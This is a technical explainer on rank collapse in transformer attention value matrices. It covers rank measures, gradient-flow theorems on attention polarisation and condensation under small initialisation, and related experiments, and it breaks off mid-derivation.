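# Why value matrices in attention layers tend toward rank one, and what low rank means for what a model learns

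## What a value matrix does and how its rank is measured

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer revises these vectors, and the network uses the last token's final vector to predict the next token. Most components process each token separately, but attention lets one token's vector draw on the others. Query and key matrices determine which tokens to draw from, and a value matrix determines what to copy from them.

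Several mathematical analyses of simplified transformers find that training pushes the value matrix toward rank one, where it can copy only a single number from each token. Measurements of large trained models often give much higher rank. These results conflict partly because "rank" refers to several measures, which can give very different values for the same matrix, and because researchers apply the word to at least four different objects.

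### One attention head, step by step

The input to an attention layer is n tokens, represented by vectors x₁, …, xₙ of length d, which form the columns of a matrix X. The layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head has its own query, key and value matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, which shrink a vector of length d to a shorter one of length h (the head dimension), and an output projection W_O, which expands a vector of length h back to length d.

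Suppose the head is updating token i. It forms a query W_Q xᵢ and, for every token j that it may read, a key W_K xⱼ. The score sⱼ is the dot product of the two, divided by √h. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

These are the attention weights, and together they make up a column a. What follows is the value side, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, lay out in three steps. The head computes a value vector W_V xⱼ for each token, averages the value vectors using the attention weights, and multiplies the result by W_O. In one line:

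head output = W_O W_V X a

The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and a skip connection adds that sum to the token's existing vector. Elhage and colleagues stress that separate parts of a head determine which tokens it reads from and what information it takes from them. The queries and keys affect the output only through the attention weights a, while W_O W_V is a fixed linear map applied to every token's vector, regardless of the token's position.

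Many papers stack tokens as rows, which puts the value matrix on the right and transposes it. Transposing a matrix doesn't change its singular values, so results about rank hold in either convention. Some papers also write P for the output projection.

The matrix sizes already limit the rank. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, d is 768 and h is 64 (*The Communication Map of a Transformer*, 2026), so W_O W_V is a 768 × 768 matrix. Its rank cannot exceed 64 because everything the head moves passes through 64 numbers. The question is whether training takes the rank far below that limit.

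It also matters which matrix one measures. Replacing W_V with M W_V and W_O with W_O M⁻¹, for any invertible h × h matrix M, leaves the head's output unchanged because the output depends on these two matrices only through their product, W_O W_V. The value vectors V = W_V X depend on the input as well as the weights, and their rank is at most the smaller of the ranks of W_V and X. If every column of X were the same vector, V would have rank at most one, regardless of W_V.

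### Singular values, and what rank one does

Any matrix M splits into a sum of simple pieces, its singular value decomposition:

M = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors v₁, v₂, … have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The same is true of u₁, u₂, …, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are never negative. The kth piece takes the dot product of the input with vₖ, multiplies it by σₖ, and writes the result along the direction uₖ. The rank of M is the number of singular values above zero, which is the number of separate channels through which M passes information.

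A rank-one value matrix has one channel: W_V = σ u vᵀ. Applied to a token it gives σ (v·x) u, so all the value vectors are multiples of u, and the whole head reduces to

head output = (a₁ v·x₁ + … + aₙ v·xₙ) × σ W_O u

Suppose three tokens have readings v·x of 2, −1 and 4, and the attention weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The weighted average is 1.75, so the head writes 1.75 times a direction fixed by its weights. A different sentence or different attention weights would change only the multiple. Two tokens with the same reading along v supply the same content, however much they differ in other directions. The head can still attend to them selectively, because the queries and keys can use directions that the value matrix discards.

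### Measures of nearly low rank

Exact rank is nearly useless for real weight matrices because they almost always have full rank. Training starts from random numbers, a random matrix has full rank with probability one, and later steps rarely set a singular value to exactly zero. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, call the rank ill-posed because a tiny perturbation can change it. Researchers therefore use measures that depend on the sizes of the singular values as well as how many are nonzero.

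The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It lies between one and the exact rank, and its reciprocal is the share of the matrix's total squared size that lies in its top direction. Ipsen and Saibaba give the example of singular values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The exact rank is the number of values in the sequence, but the stable rank never exceeds 4/3, however long the sequence is.

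For the effective rank, divide each singular value by their sum, so that the results p₁, p₂, … behave like probabilities, and take the exponential of their entropy:

effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

*The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) proposed effective rank for signal processing, where engineers wanted to minimise rank but could not do so smoothly because rank is an integer. Effective rank equals the exact rank when all the nonzero singular values are the same size, and falls toward one as a single value grows much larger than the rest. A variant uses squared singular values. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (Li and Yao, 2026) defines both, and they differ enough that readers need to check which one a paper uses when it reports "effective rank".

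The last measure is the pseudo rank, used in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024). It is the fraction of the singular values, counted from the largest down, needed to reach 95% of their sum.

For a small matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1, the squares add up to 103, so the stable rank is 103/100, or 1.03. The singular values themselves add up to 13, so the probabilities are 10/13 and three times 1/13, with an entropy of 0.794. The pseudo rank is 4, because 95% of 13 is 12.35 and the first three values add up to only 12. The last column of the table shows the same calculations for a matrix the size of a GPT-2 head, with one singular value of 10 and sixty-three of 1.

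| Measure | 10, 1, 1, 1 | One 10 and sixty-three 1s |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 4 | 64 |
| Stable rank | 1.03 | 1.63 |
| Effective rank | 2.2 | 53 |
| Effective rank, squared version | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| Pseudo rank | 100% | 95% |

The four-value matrix is nearly rank one by its stable rank and full rank by its pseudo rank. The gap is much larger at head size, where the same 64 values give 1.63 by one measure and 53 by the other. Stable rank measures how dominant the top direction is, and a long tail of small singular values barely affects it. Effective rank and pseudo rank mostly reflect that tail. A reported stable rank of 1.6 and a reported pseudo rank of 95% may therefore describe the same weights.

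Sixty-four equal singular values, the flattest spectrum possible, have a pseudo rank of 61/64, which is also 95%, so the measure does not distinguish that spectrum from the one in the last column. For the 768 × 768 product W_O W_V, the pseudo rank also depends on whether one divides by 64 or by 768. Dividing by 768 would give even a head with a perfectly flat spectrum a score of only 8%.

The exact rank of a product never exceeds that of either factor, but Ipsen and Saibaba show that this bound does not hold for stable rank, and that multiplying by an invertible matrix can raise the stable rank from its minimum to its maximum. Suppose W_V has singular values 10 and 1, and W_O amplifies the weaker output direction of W_V by a factor of ten while leaving the other unchanged. Each matrix has a stable rank of 1.01, but their product has a stable rank of 2. A low stable rank for W_V alone is therefore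 weak evidence about what the head does, unless someone has also measured the product.

### Four things called low rank or rank collapse

When the value weights collapse, W_V or W_O W_V approaches rank one and the head loses channels for content. The theoretical papers usually state this as a limit over training time. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (Chen and Luo, 2025) gives two definitions. A matrix condenses when all its rows (or all its columns) line up with a single direction, up to sign. It undergoes asymptotic rank-k collapse when the matrix, divided by its overall size, tends to a limit of rank k or less. For example, if one singular value grows like t² and the others grow like t, the rescaled matrix tends to rank one even though every singular value is growing without bound. Collapse to rank one in this sense means that one direction has grown faster than the others, which may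 still carry a lot of content.

The score between two tokens depends on W_Kᵀ W_Q, the product of the key and query weights. If that product has rank one, each score is a number computed from the first token times a number computed from the second. The head can then choose only crudely which tokens to attend to, but this doesn't limit what it copies from them. In the one-layer transformer that Chen and Luo analyse, the value weights condense first, while the key and query weights are nearly still, and the key-query weights collapse later.

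The attention pattern is an n × n matrix whose columns hold the attention weights of the n tokens, and it changes with every input. If every token spreads its attention evenly over the whole text, or if every token attends only to the first one, all the columns are identical and the pattern has rank one. In models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Li and Yao show that when attention is spread evenly over those tokens, the exact rank is n, but the stable rank grows only like the logarithm of n; for 512 tokens their bounds put it between 1.7 and 6.8. They also prove, for an idealised model of the scores, that softmax preserves a few dominant directions and shrinks the rest toward zero. *Mind the Gap*, a study of networks at random initialisation, describes a related effect called "rank collapse in width", which sets in within a single layer as the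 text gets longer. All of these effects can occur even when the value matrix has full rank.

**The token representations.** In token rank collapse the vectors of different tokens drift toward one another from layer to layer until the network can no longer tell them apart. The best-known result on the subject, and the source of much of the confusion, is by Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*. They studied "pure" attention, a stack of attention layers with no skip connections and no feedforward blocks (the layers that process each token separately). Subtract from every token the one common vector that leaves the least behind, and call the size of what is left r. For a network of L layers with H heads each, they proved that

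r after L layers ≤ (4βH/√h)^((3^L − 1)/2) × (r at the start)^(3^L)

where β bounds the size of the weights. Each layer roughly cubes the differences between tokens. With the constant set to one, a starting difference of 0.1 falls to 0.001 after one layer and to a billionth after two, which is what "doubly exponential" means. The bound guarantees collapse only for small weights and inputs that start out fairly similar, but Dong and colleagues saw collapse well outside that range in their experiments.

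With skip connections, each layer adds to the old vectors instead of replacing them, so one route through the network always bypasses every attention layer and delivers the original tokens intact. Dong and colleagues show that, with these connections, there are infinitely many settings of the weights for which the differences between tokens do not shrink at any depth. Their simplest example sets every value matrix to zero, so the matrices have the lowest possible rank and the tokens still stay distinct. When they removed the skip connections from the language models BERT, Albert and XLNet, the tokens collapsed within a few layers.

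How well a skip connection protects against rank collapse depends on its strength. Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, proves that for almost every rank-deficient input, an attention layer with a skip connection raises the exact rank of the token matrix. But a tiny perturbation can raise exact rank while leaving the tokens nearly identical. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, track the similarity between tokens directly and find a minimum skip strength that depends on the network's depth. A 60-layer model that started below this minimum failed to train. A skip connection can also be too strong. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, shows for feedforward blocks that when the skip path dominates, a deep network acts like a collection of shallow ones.

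The value weights and the token representations are the most important pair to distinguish, because either can collapse without the other. If a pure attention layer attends evenly and its W_O W_V is the identity matrix, which has full rank, every token becomes the average of all tokens in a single step. If a layer with a skip connection has a rank-one value matrix, each token moves a little along one direction and otherwise stays the same. Some experimental evidence also supports this distinction. In networks of 9 to 11 million parameters, *Force without transmission* (2026) traces token collapse to a weakened skip connection. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights at every training step, is one suspected cause of low-rank value matrices, but steadily raising it produced no token collapse when the skip connection was intact.

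### Gradient flow

Most of the proofs about value matrices concern an idealised form of training. Ordinary gradient descent nudges the weights θ in the direction that lowers the loss L, the measure of error, by a step of size η:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

As the step size in gradient descent shrinks toward zero, the updates approach a smooth path called gradient flow, which obeys the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Mathematicians can analyse this path with calculus and prove, for example, that one quantity never overtakes another along the way. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) acknowledge in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* that gradient flow omits the finite size of real steps, the randomness of training on small batches of data, and optimisers that adapt the step size during training.

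Those omissions matter in some cases and not in others. For the loss θ²/2, gradient flow converges to zero from any starting point. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 also converges to zero, in small steps, but with η = 2.5 it multiplies θ by −1.5 at every step and diverges. Large language models train with adaptive optimisers on random batches, so a theorem about gradient flow is a good reason to look for an effect in them but doesn't prove that the effect occurs.

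### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree about why value matrices tend toward rank one. Varre and colleagues simplify attention to a matrix V of value vectors times a softmax and train both parts together. They find that V becomes approximately rank one while attention settles on a single token. Chen and Luo start from very small initial weights and observe condensation in the first phase of training. Others attribute the low rank to weight decay. It is also possible that the task needs only one number from each token, in which case a rank-one value matrix is sufficient, and this is hard to rule out in any given experiment. These explanations lead to different predictions. For example, if weight decay is responsible, turning it off should bring the rank back up.

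Large models may not show the effect. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay lowers the rank of the value-output product, but that the usual setting of 0.1 leaves it close to full rank.

Even if low rank is well established, it might not matter much, because a layer has many heads. Together, 64 rank-one heads that write in different directions can pass on as many numbers as a single head of rank 64. Low rank could limit the information a model passes on, help it filter out noise, or just make its heads easier to interpret, depending on what the discarded directions would have carried.

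## The view that training values and attention scores together produces rank one

An attention head can produce the same output in many ways. For example, it can average the value vectors of many tokens, or put all its attention on one token whose value vector already equals the output. Varre and colleagues ask which of these solutions gradient descent tends to reach when it trains the values and the attention scores together.

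Their proof, for a very small model, shows that training values and attention scores together makes attention settle on one token, but that the value vectors would tend toward rank one even if the attention never changed.

### The value-softmax model

The model has one head and one input of p tokens. Its parameters are a matrix V, whose columns v₀, v₁, … are the tokens' value vectors, and a vector a of attention scores. (Here a stands for the scores and s for the attention weights, the reverse of the earlier formulas for a full head.) The attention weights are s = softmax(a), and the output is

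β = V s = s₀v₀ + s₁v₁ + …

The loss ℓ(β) depends only on this output, and gradient flow can change every entry of V and a independently. A real head, unlike this model, computes V as W_V X and the scores from queries and keys, using the same few matrices for every text.

Let r = −∇ℓ(β), the direction in which the output should move to lower the loss fastest. We can call it the error vector. Suppose the entry of V in row k and column j increases by a tiny amount ε. The kth coordinate of β then increases by ε sⱼ, and the loss falls by ε rₖ sⱼ. Collecting these effects for every entry gives

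dV/dt = r sᵀ

The right-hand side is a column times a row, so the change in V at each moment is a rank-one matrix. Every value vector moves in the same direction, r, at a speed proportional to the attention its token receives. *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022) proves that a single example's gradient also has rank at most one for any fully connected layer.

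A sum of rank-one steps can still have any rank, because r and s may both turn during training. The total stays at rank one if r keeps its direction, and with logistic loss it does. Varre and colleagues assume that a fixed vector β* reads the output, and that training should make the dot product β*·β as large as possible:

L = log(1 + exp(−β*·β))

The error vector is then

r = γ β*, where γ = 1/(1 + exp(β*·β))

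It always points along β*, and only its length changes. Adding up the steps from time 0 to time t gives

V(t) = V(0) + β* c(t)ᵀ, where c(t) = ∫₀ᵗ γ s dτ

The change in V has rank exactly one at all times, however the attention scores change. V itself usually has full rank, because V(0) does, and it approaches rank one only if the change outgrows V(0).

The second term would outgrow the first even if attention were frozen. With s fixed, c(t) would be a multiple of s that grows without limit, because the logistic loss never quite reaches zero and training keeps increasing c(t). If the scores are trained too, their training determines the direction of c(t).

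### How attention settles on one token

Let uⱼ = β*·vⱼ, the projection of token j's value vector onto the target direction. It measures how useful the token is for lowering the loss. The model then reduces to two equations for each token:

duⱼ/dt = γ ‖β*‖² sⱼ

daⱼ/dt = γ sⱼ (uⱼ − ū), where ū = s₀u₀ + s₁u₁ + …

The paper's main text has minus signs before both right-hand sides, which would make the loss rise. The derivation in its appendix gives the plus signs used here.

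During training, attention makes a token's value vector more useful, and tokens that are more useful than average gain attention. Suppose two tokens receive equal attention, and their value vectors have projections of 0.2 and 0 onto a target vector of length one. Both projections initially rise at the same rate, about 0.24 per unit of time. But the more useful token's attention score rises at 0.024, while the other's falls at the same rate. The more useful token soon has slightly more attention, so its projection grows faster, which increases its attention further. Varre and colleagues compare this to replicator dynamics in evolutionary theory, where a type spreads if it is fitter than the population average.

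Their first theorem assumes that all the scores start equal and that no two projections start equal, which random initial values satisfy with probability one. Number the tokens from the most useful to the least useful at the start. The theorem then has two parts. The order of the projections never changes and the attention weights take on the same order (order preservation), and the gap between any two projections keeps widening (repulsion). The proof follows two gaps between a pair of tokens i and j, with A = exp(a₀) + exp(a₁) + …:

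d/dt (uᵢ − uⱼ) = γ ‖β*‖² (sᵢ − sⱼ)

d/dt (exp(−aⱼ) − exp(−aᵢ)) = (γ/A)(uᵢ − uⱼ)

The average ū has cancelled out, so each gap determines how the other changes. The product of the two gaps starts at zero and its derivative is never negative, so it becomes and stays positive. Neither gap can shrink back to zero, so the tokens can't change places.

The winner is therefore the token whose initial value vector happened to lean furthest toward β*, even if another token would have served just as well.

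The second theorem shows how far the process goes. If δ is the smallest initial gap between two projections, then for every token j other than the winner,

sⱼ/s₀ ≤ 1 / (1 + (δ/p) ∫₀ᵗ γ dτ)

The integral grows without limit, as log t. This leads to polarisation, in which the winner's attention weight tends to one, while the other weights and the loss tend to zero.

The theorem describes the limit, and its bound is weak at any realistic time. With ten tokens and a smallest gap of 0.01, it guarantees that the ratio of another token's attention to the winning token's has halved only once the integral reaches 1,000, which takes a time of around e¹⁰⁰⁰. Attention polarises much faster than this because the gaps widen as it shifts, and the paper's simulations show one weight rising to one while the others fall towards zero.

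### How close V gets to rank one, and how slowly

The statement about rank is a lemma in the appendix that the winner's projection grows like log t while all the other projections stay bounded. The argument below is for a target of length one.

Once the winner holds most of the attention, its projection obeys du₀/dt ≈ exp(−u₀), which has the solution u₀ ≈ log t. It follows that γ shrinks like 1/t. The gap between the winner and any other token j also grows like log t, which speeds up the loss of attention. The ratio qⱼ = sⱼ/s₀ satisfies

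dqⱼ/dt ≤ −C qⱼ² (log t)/t

for some positive constant C, and integrating this shows that qⱼ falls at least as fast as 1/log² t. Token j's own projection therefore grows no faster than a constant times 1/(t log² t). The total of that over all time is finite, so the projection stays bounded.

The published proof has ≥ in the inequality for qⱼ, which would give a lower bound on the rival's attention, but the argument needs an upper bound. The sign should be ≤, because the term the proof drops at this step is negative. With that correction, the lemma holds.

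So one entry of c(t) grows without bound, and V(t) divided by its norm tends to a matrix with a single nonzero column, which points along β*. Only the rescaled matrix approaches rank one, because the other value vectors keep roughly their initial size and most of their differences, even though the head no longer attends to them.

The growth is so slow that training a million times longer adds only about 14 to the growing term, since the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. The table shows the effect on a 64 × 64 matrix V whose entries start out random with variance 1/64. The figures are approximate and come from standard formulas for large random matrices with one added direction.

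| Size of the learned rank-one part | Further training needed | Stable rank of V | Effective rank of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | | 17 | 52 |
| 7 | | 2.2 | 46 |
| 14 | 1,100 times as long | 1.3 | 37 |
| 28 | 1.2 million times as long | 1.08 | 25 |

V's stable rank gets close to one fairly soon, but its effective rank is still in the dozens after more training than anyone could carry out. Both results are compatible with the theorem, because the random starting matrix remains in V but makes up a shrinking share of it. Convergence is slow because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls, so an optimiser that rescales small gradients may converge faster.

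### What changes with squared loss

With squared loss, ½‖β* − β‖², the output β has to match β* instead of growing along it forever. Varre and colleagues start V at zero and give the tokens slightly different attention weights. The error β* − β then points along β* throughout, and V equals β*uᵀ/‖β*‖², which has rank exactly one from the first step onward.

With squared loss, however, attention polarises only partly. The equations for u and a are the same as before, except that γ is now 1 − (u·s)/‖β*‖². From the same starting point, the model would therefore follow the same path under both losses, but with squared loss it stops partway, when the output reaches the target. The error shrinks exponentially fast, so the total push on the scores is finite.

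The equations also give an estimate of how far polarisation goes. If attention starts almost even, the differences between tokens grow, to a first approximation, by a factor of cosh(‖β*‖) before training stops. For a target of length one, the factor is about 1.5, so a token that starts 1% above the average weight ends about 1.5% above it. For a target of length three, the factor is about 10. Varre and colleagues find more polarisation in regression problems that gradient descent solves slowly, which is consistent with the equations because a slower approach to the target leaves more time for attention to shift.

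With squared loss, V ends up near rank one only if it starts near zero. If V(0) is random, the parts of it that don't point along β* shrink only in the direction set by the attention weights, and the rest remains. The learned part stops growing once the output is correct, so it can't outweigh what remains of V(0). With logistic loss, the learned part eventually outweighs any starting value. A language model's cross-entropy loss is closer to logistic loss, but weights that start small may also align early in training for other reasons.

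### Linear networks already show rank one

Researchers knew of the tendency toward rank one before they looked for it in attention. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, study networks that only multiply their input by a series of matrices, W₁ to W_L, and output a single number. The networks are trained to separate two classes of examples that a straight boundary can separate perfectly. Ji and Telgarsky prove that under gradient flow every matrix, divided by its norm, tends to a rank-one matrix, and that each layer's main output direction lines up with the next layer's main input direction.

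Their proof rests on a quantity that training cannot change. For neighbouring layers, the difference

Wₖ₊₁ᵀ Wₖ₊₁ − Wₖ Wₖᵀ

stays constant under gradient flow. The last matrix has a single row, because the network has a single output, so its rank is one. The layer below has to match it apart from a fixed discrepancy, and the same goes for the layer below that, all the way down. Ji and Telgarsky show that in each layer the sum of the squared singular values exceeds the largest squared singular value by at most D, a number that depends only on the initial weights. Dividing by the largest squared singular value gives

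stable rank of Wₖ ≤ 1 + D/σ₁²

The loss reaches zero only at infinity, so σ₁ grows without limit and the stable rank tends to one. Unlike the value-softmax theorem, this result covers a data set with any number of examples, but it requires a single output.

Varre and colleagues acknowledge that V still tends to rank one if the softmax is replaced with the identity function, which makes the value-softmax model a two-layer linear network. Softmax changes which input direction survives. In a linear network, that direction can mix all the coordinates, whereas under softmax it lines up with a single coordinate, and so with a single token. They attribute this alignment to the joint training of scores and values, and the mathematics supports this.

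Low rank might instead come from the set of functions that attention can represent, if the best fit to a typical target were often low-rank. In *Do Neural Models Prefer Their Submodels?*, Ribot, Alexandr and Seigal (2026) study this possibility for lightning attention, a version of attention without the softmax. They ask whether more than a negligible share of targets have a best fit, at least locally, that lies in a simpler submodel. For ordinary matrices the share is negligible, because the best rank-5 approximation to a matrix of higher rank always has rank exactly 5.

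The same holds for most of lightning attention. With several tokens, Ribot and colleagues find no preference for key-query products of lower rank than the architecture allows, if it allows more than rank one. When the architecture restricts that product to rank one, they find no preference for rank-one value matrices either, as long as the head outputs more than one number. They conclude that a preference for low rank must usually come from somewhere else, such as the course of training or structure in the target. Their result supports studying training dynamics, as Varre and colleagues do, although lightning attention leaves out the softmax that polarisation depends on.

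### Experiments on transformers

Varre and colleagues also look for polarisation in working transformers. They trained two-layer models on an induction task. Each sequence contains randomly chosen tokens followed by a cue that refers to one of them, and the model must output the token that came after that one. An induction head can do this by finding the earlier token and copying the one after it, but there is nothing useful to find until the cue appears. Varre and colleagues counted a second-layer head as a sink head if, at the positions of the random tokens, it put more than 90% of its attention on the first token of the sequence.

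They compared softmax with several other ways of turning scores into weights. Functions that keep the weights positive and make them sum to one consistently produced more sink heads than functions that are unnormalised or allow negative weights. This agrees with the theory, because normalisation subtracts the average ū in the equation for the scores. In the small model, sigmoid and ReLU, which treat each score separately, also didn't lead to polarisation, but squaring the scores and dividing by their total could.

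One variation makes the result harder to interpret because it fits two explanations. In the runs with sinks, the loss included a small penalty for poor predictions on the random tokens. When Varre and colleagues removed this penalty, sinks almost disappeared for every type of attention. The theory predicts this, since without a loss at those positions no gradient pushes the attention there to polarise. But we would expect the same result if the sink solves a problem posed by the task, with the model using the first token to keep its output constant when it can't predict anything.

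At a larger scale, Varre and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter language models with matching training compute and settings, one using softmax attention and the other unnormalised sigmoid attention. On 1,000 text samples of up to 256 tokens, they measured the average share of each head's attention that went to its top token. Attention was much more concentrated in the softmax model's heads.

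They last tested the consequences for a classifier. They divided a vocabulary into four groups and built each input from ten tokens of one group, and the model had to identify the group. Any one token reveals the answer, so no token is more useful than another. They then took two inputs from different groups and swapped the token that received the most attention in each. In a softmax model with one layer and one head, this swap often reversed the prediction, even though the other nine tokens still came from the original group. The effect weakened as they added heads and layers, because different heads had concentrated on different tokens.

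Of the three experiments, the classifier is the best evidence for a bias that comes from training, since an even spread of attention would also have solved the task. But all three measure attention weights, not the singular values of a value matrix, so they support the theory's claim about polarisation without testing its claim about rank.

In the small model, V changes by a rank-one matrix under sigmoid attention as well, because the error vector still points along β*. The pair of 7-billion-parameter models would allow a direct test of whether polarisation lowers the rank of value matrices in large models. If it does, the softmax model's value matrices should have lower rank than the sigmoid model's. If the fixed error direction is responsible instead, the ranks should be about the same.

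### From one target direction to many

The theorem concerns the free value vectors of a single input. A real value matrix W_V receives a push from every prediction in every text. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, work out the gradient for such a head. In their set-up, W_O converts the head's output directly into scores for K possible answers. The error vector at position i, with its sign chosen to point downhill, is

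rᵢ = W_Oᵀ(e − pᵢ)

where pᵢ holds the K predicted probabilities and e has a one for the correct answer and zeros elsewhere. If x̄ᵢ is the average of the token vectors, weighted by the attention at position i, then their result becomes

dW_V/dt = r₁x̄₁ᵀ + r₂x̄₂ᵀ + …

The sum has one rank-one term for each prediction. Its rank can't exceed the number of linearly independent error vectors or the number of linearly independent averages x̄ᵢ.

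This leads to a simple bound, which is a derivation from their formula and not one of their theorems. The entries of e sum to one, and so do the entries of pᵢ, so the entries of e − pᵢ sum to zero. All such vectors lie in a space of K − 1 dimensions. Multiplying them by a fixed matrix W_Oᵀ can't add dimensions. If W_O stays fixed during training, it follows that

rank of W_V(t) − W_V(0) ≤ K − 1

With two possible answers, the change in W_V has rank at most one for any number of examples and any attention pattern. This also holds for plain gradient descent with finite steps and random batches, because the bound applies to each step separately. The two-answer task and the fixed readout are enough to derive the bound, so the scores do not need to be trained.

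*Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (2019), an earlier paper, reaches a similar conclusion for a weight matrix followed by a readout vector that is trained rather than fixed, with logistic loss and two classes. If the matrix starts at zero, training changes only the length of the readout vector, and the matrix never exceeds rank one.

The bound rises with the number of answers. For four classes, as in the classifier experiment, it is three. For a language model choosing among tens of thousands of tokens, it is far above GPT-2's head dimension of 64, so it does not restrict W_V. In deeper networks, the bound does not apply even with two answers, because the layers above the head pass the error back through nonlinear functions that depend on the input, so the errors reaching the head can point in many directions.

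Varre and colleagues' analysis requires the gradient to stay aligned with a single target direction. They list this as a key limitation because the gradient may not stay aligned in practice. They still find polarisation in regression problems where the gradient does not stay aligned, but those problems also have only one target vector.

Studies of networks that must choose among many answers find that the matrices learn many directions. In *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), a simplified two-layer model with a vocabulary of 65 characters learns to copy characters that appeared earlier in a sequence. The output matrix of the copying head needs a rank-one term for each character, linking that character's input vector to its output vector. The vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the ideal matrix has rank 65. Gradient descent learns these links before the attention scores become useful.

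Linear networks with more than two classes behave similarly. *How Cross-Entropy Learns Data Modes* analyses a two-layer linear network with classes of unequal size and finds that directions emerge one after another, and that the singular value of each active direction grows without limit. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* proves that such a network, with a suitable initialisation, converges to neural collapse, where the classes are spread out symmetrically and K classes occupy K − 1 directions. Cross-entropy training can therefore produce unlimited growth, as in the value-softmax model, without producing rank one.

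The feedback between scores and values also changes when a head contributes to many predictions. Agarwal and colleagues derive the same loop, in which a helpful value vector receives more attention and then moves to reduce the errors of the positions that attend to it. A single movement can help all of those positions if their errors are similar. When the errors conflict, either the value vector's update is a compromise between them, or different value vectors specialise in different groups of positions and so spread the values over several directions.

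### Polarisation onto a shared token

There is still one way in which joint training could push W_V itself toward rank one in a model with many possible answers, and it works through the averages x̄ᵢ instead of the errors. Suppose a head puts all its attention on the first token at every position of every text. In a model that generates text, the first token can attend only to itself. If it is always the same start marker, its vector x₀ is identical in every text. Every average x̄ᵢ then equals x₀, and the gradient becomes

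dW_V/dt = (r₁ + r₂ + …) x₀ᵀ

This has rank one however many answers there are. Varre and colleagues treat a similar case when they extend their theorem to many positions that all need the same output. Attention at every position then converges on the same token, and they offer this as an explanation of attention sinks.

In the theorem, the winning token's value vector grows without limit, but in real language models the value vectors of attention sink tokens tend to shrink. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a feedback loop in which softmax moves attention toward tokens with small value vectors, and the attention they receive makes those vectors smaller still. The head ends up adding almost nothing, which is useful when the rest of the network can already predict the next token and anything the head added would do harm. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*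 (2026) reports that setting the first token's value vector to zero in every head of two trained language models caused only a negligible drop in performance.

Some sinks are closer to the theorem. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found both kinds in large image models. Many sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal size. In deeper layers, some sinks had value vectors of normal size and gave all the tokens nearly the same update. The attention pattern makes such an update close to rank one, whatever the rank of W_V.

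A shrinking sink value doesn't require a low-rank value matrix either. To remove the first token's contribution, W_V only has to send x₀ to zero. In GPT-2, W_V sends at least 704 independent directions to zero even at full rank, and x₀ can be one of them.

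## The view that small initial weights produce rank one early in training

In the value-softmax model, the value vectors approach rank one slowly and would reach it only after infinite training. Chen and Luo find that the value matrix also tends toward rank one early in training, when every weight is still close to zero. While the weights are that small, the training data affect the loss through a single direction, and the value matrix aligns with it. Work on related models suggests that this stage is temporary and that training then adds further directions one at a time.

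### The loss when every weight is tiny

Evidence that small initial weights help language models to reason led Chen and Luo to the question. Their model is a one-layer transformer with a single head, a feedforward block and no skip connection. It reads s tokens and outputs one number f, whose sign answers a yes-or-no question about the sequence:

f = w₂ᵀ tanh(W₁ W_V X a)

Here a holds the attention weights of the last token, W₁ is a feedforward matrix, and the vector w₂ turns the result into a number. The tanh function squeezes large inputs toward ±1 but leaves small ones almost unchanged. W_V is a d × d matrix, and there is no separate W_O. All the weights start as random numbers with standard deviation ε, which is far below one.

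Counting powers of ε shows which weights matter at first. Each attention score contains a product of query and key weights, so it is of order ε². Softmax turns scores close to zero into nearly equal weights, so every token receives 1/s of the attention, give or take a correction of order ε². The tanh makes almost no difference at this size. What remains is

f ≈ w₂ᵀ W₁ W_V x̄

where x̄ is the plain average of the tokens. This is a product of three small factors, so it is of order ε³, while queries and keys first appear in terms of order ε⁵. Differentiating removes one factor, which leaves a gradient of order ε² for W_V and of order ε⁴ for W_Q and W_K. With ε = 0.01, the gradient for W_V is about 10,000 times as large.

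The loss is the average of exp(−y f), where the label y is 1 or −1. For small f, exp(−y f) is close to 1 − y f, so over n training sequences

L ≈ 1 − (1/n) w₂ᵀ W₁ W_V (y₁x̄₁ + … + yₙx̄ₙ)

The data enter only through the vector in brackets. Chen and Luo rescale it to length one and call the result the condensation direction, v. If all the sequences have the same number of tokens, v is the sum of all tokens in positive sequences minus the sum of all tokens in negative sequences, rescaled to length one.

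Suppose the positive sequence consists of the tokens (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the negative one of (0, 1) and (1, 1). The token sums are (2, 1) and (1, 2), their difference is (1, −1), and v = (1, −1)/√2. The projection onto v is 0.71 for (1, 0), −0.71 for (0, 1), and zero for the shared token (1, 1). A value matrix that keeps only the component along v therefore preserves what separates the classes on average and drops what they have in common. If the classes differed only in token order, the difference between their sums would be zero, so the leading term would vanish and the analysis would not apply.

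### From tiny weights to one direction

Under gradient flow, with time rescaled to remove constants, the approximate loss gives

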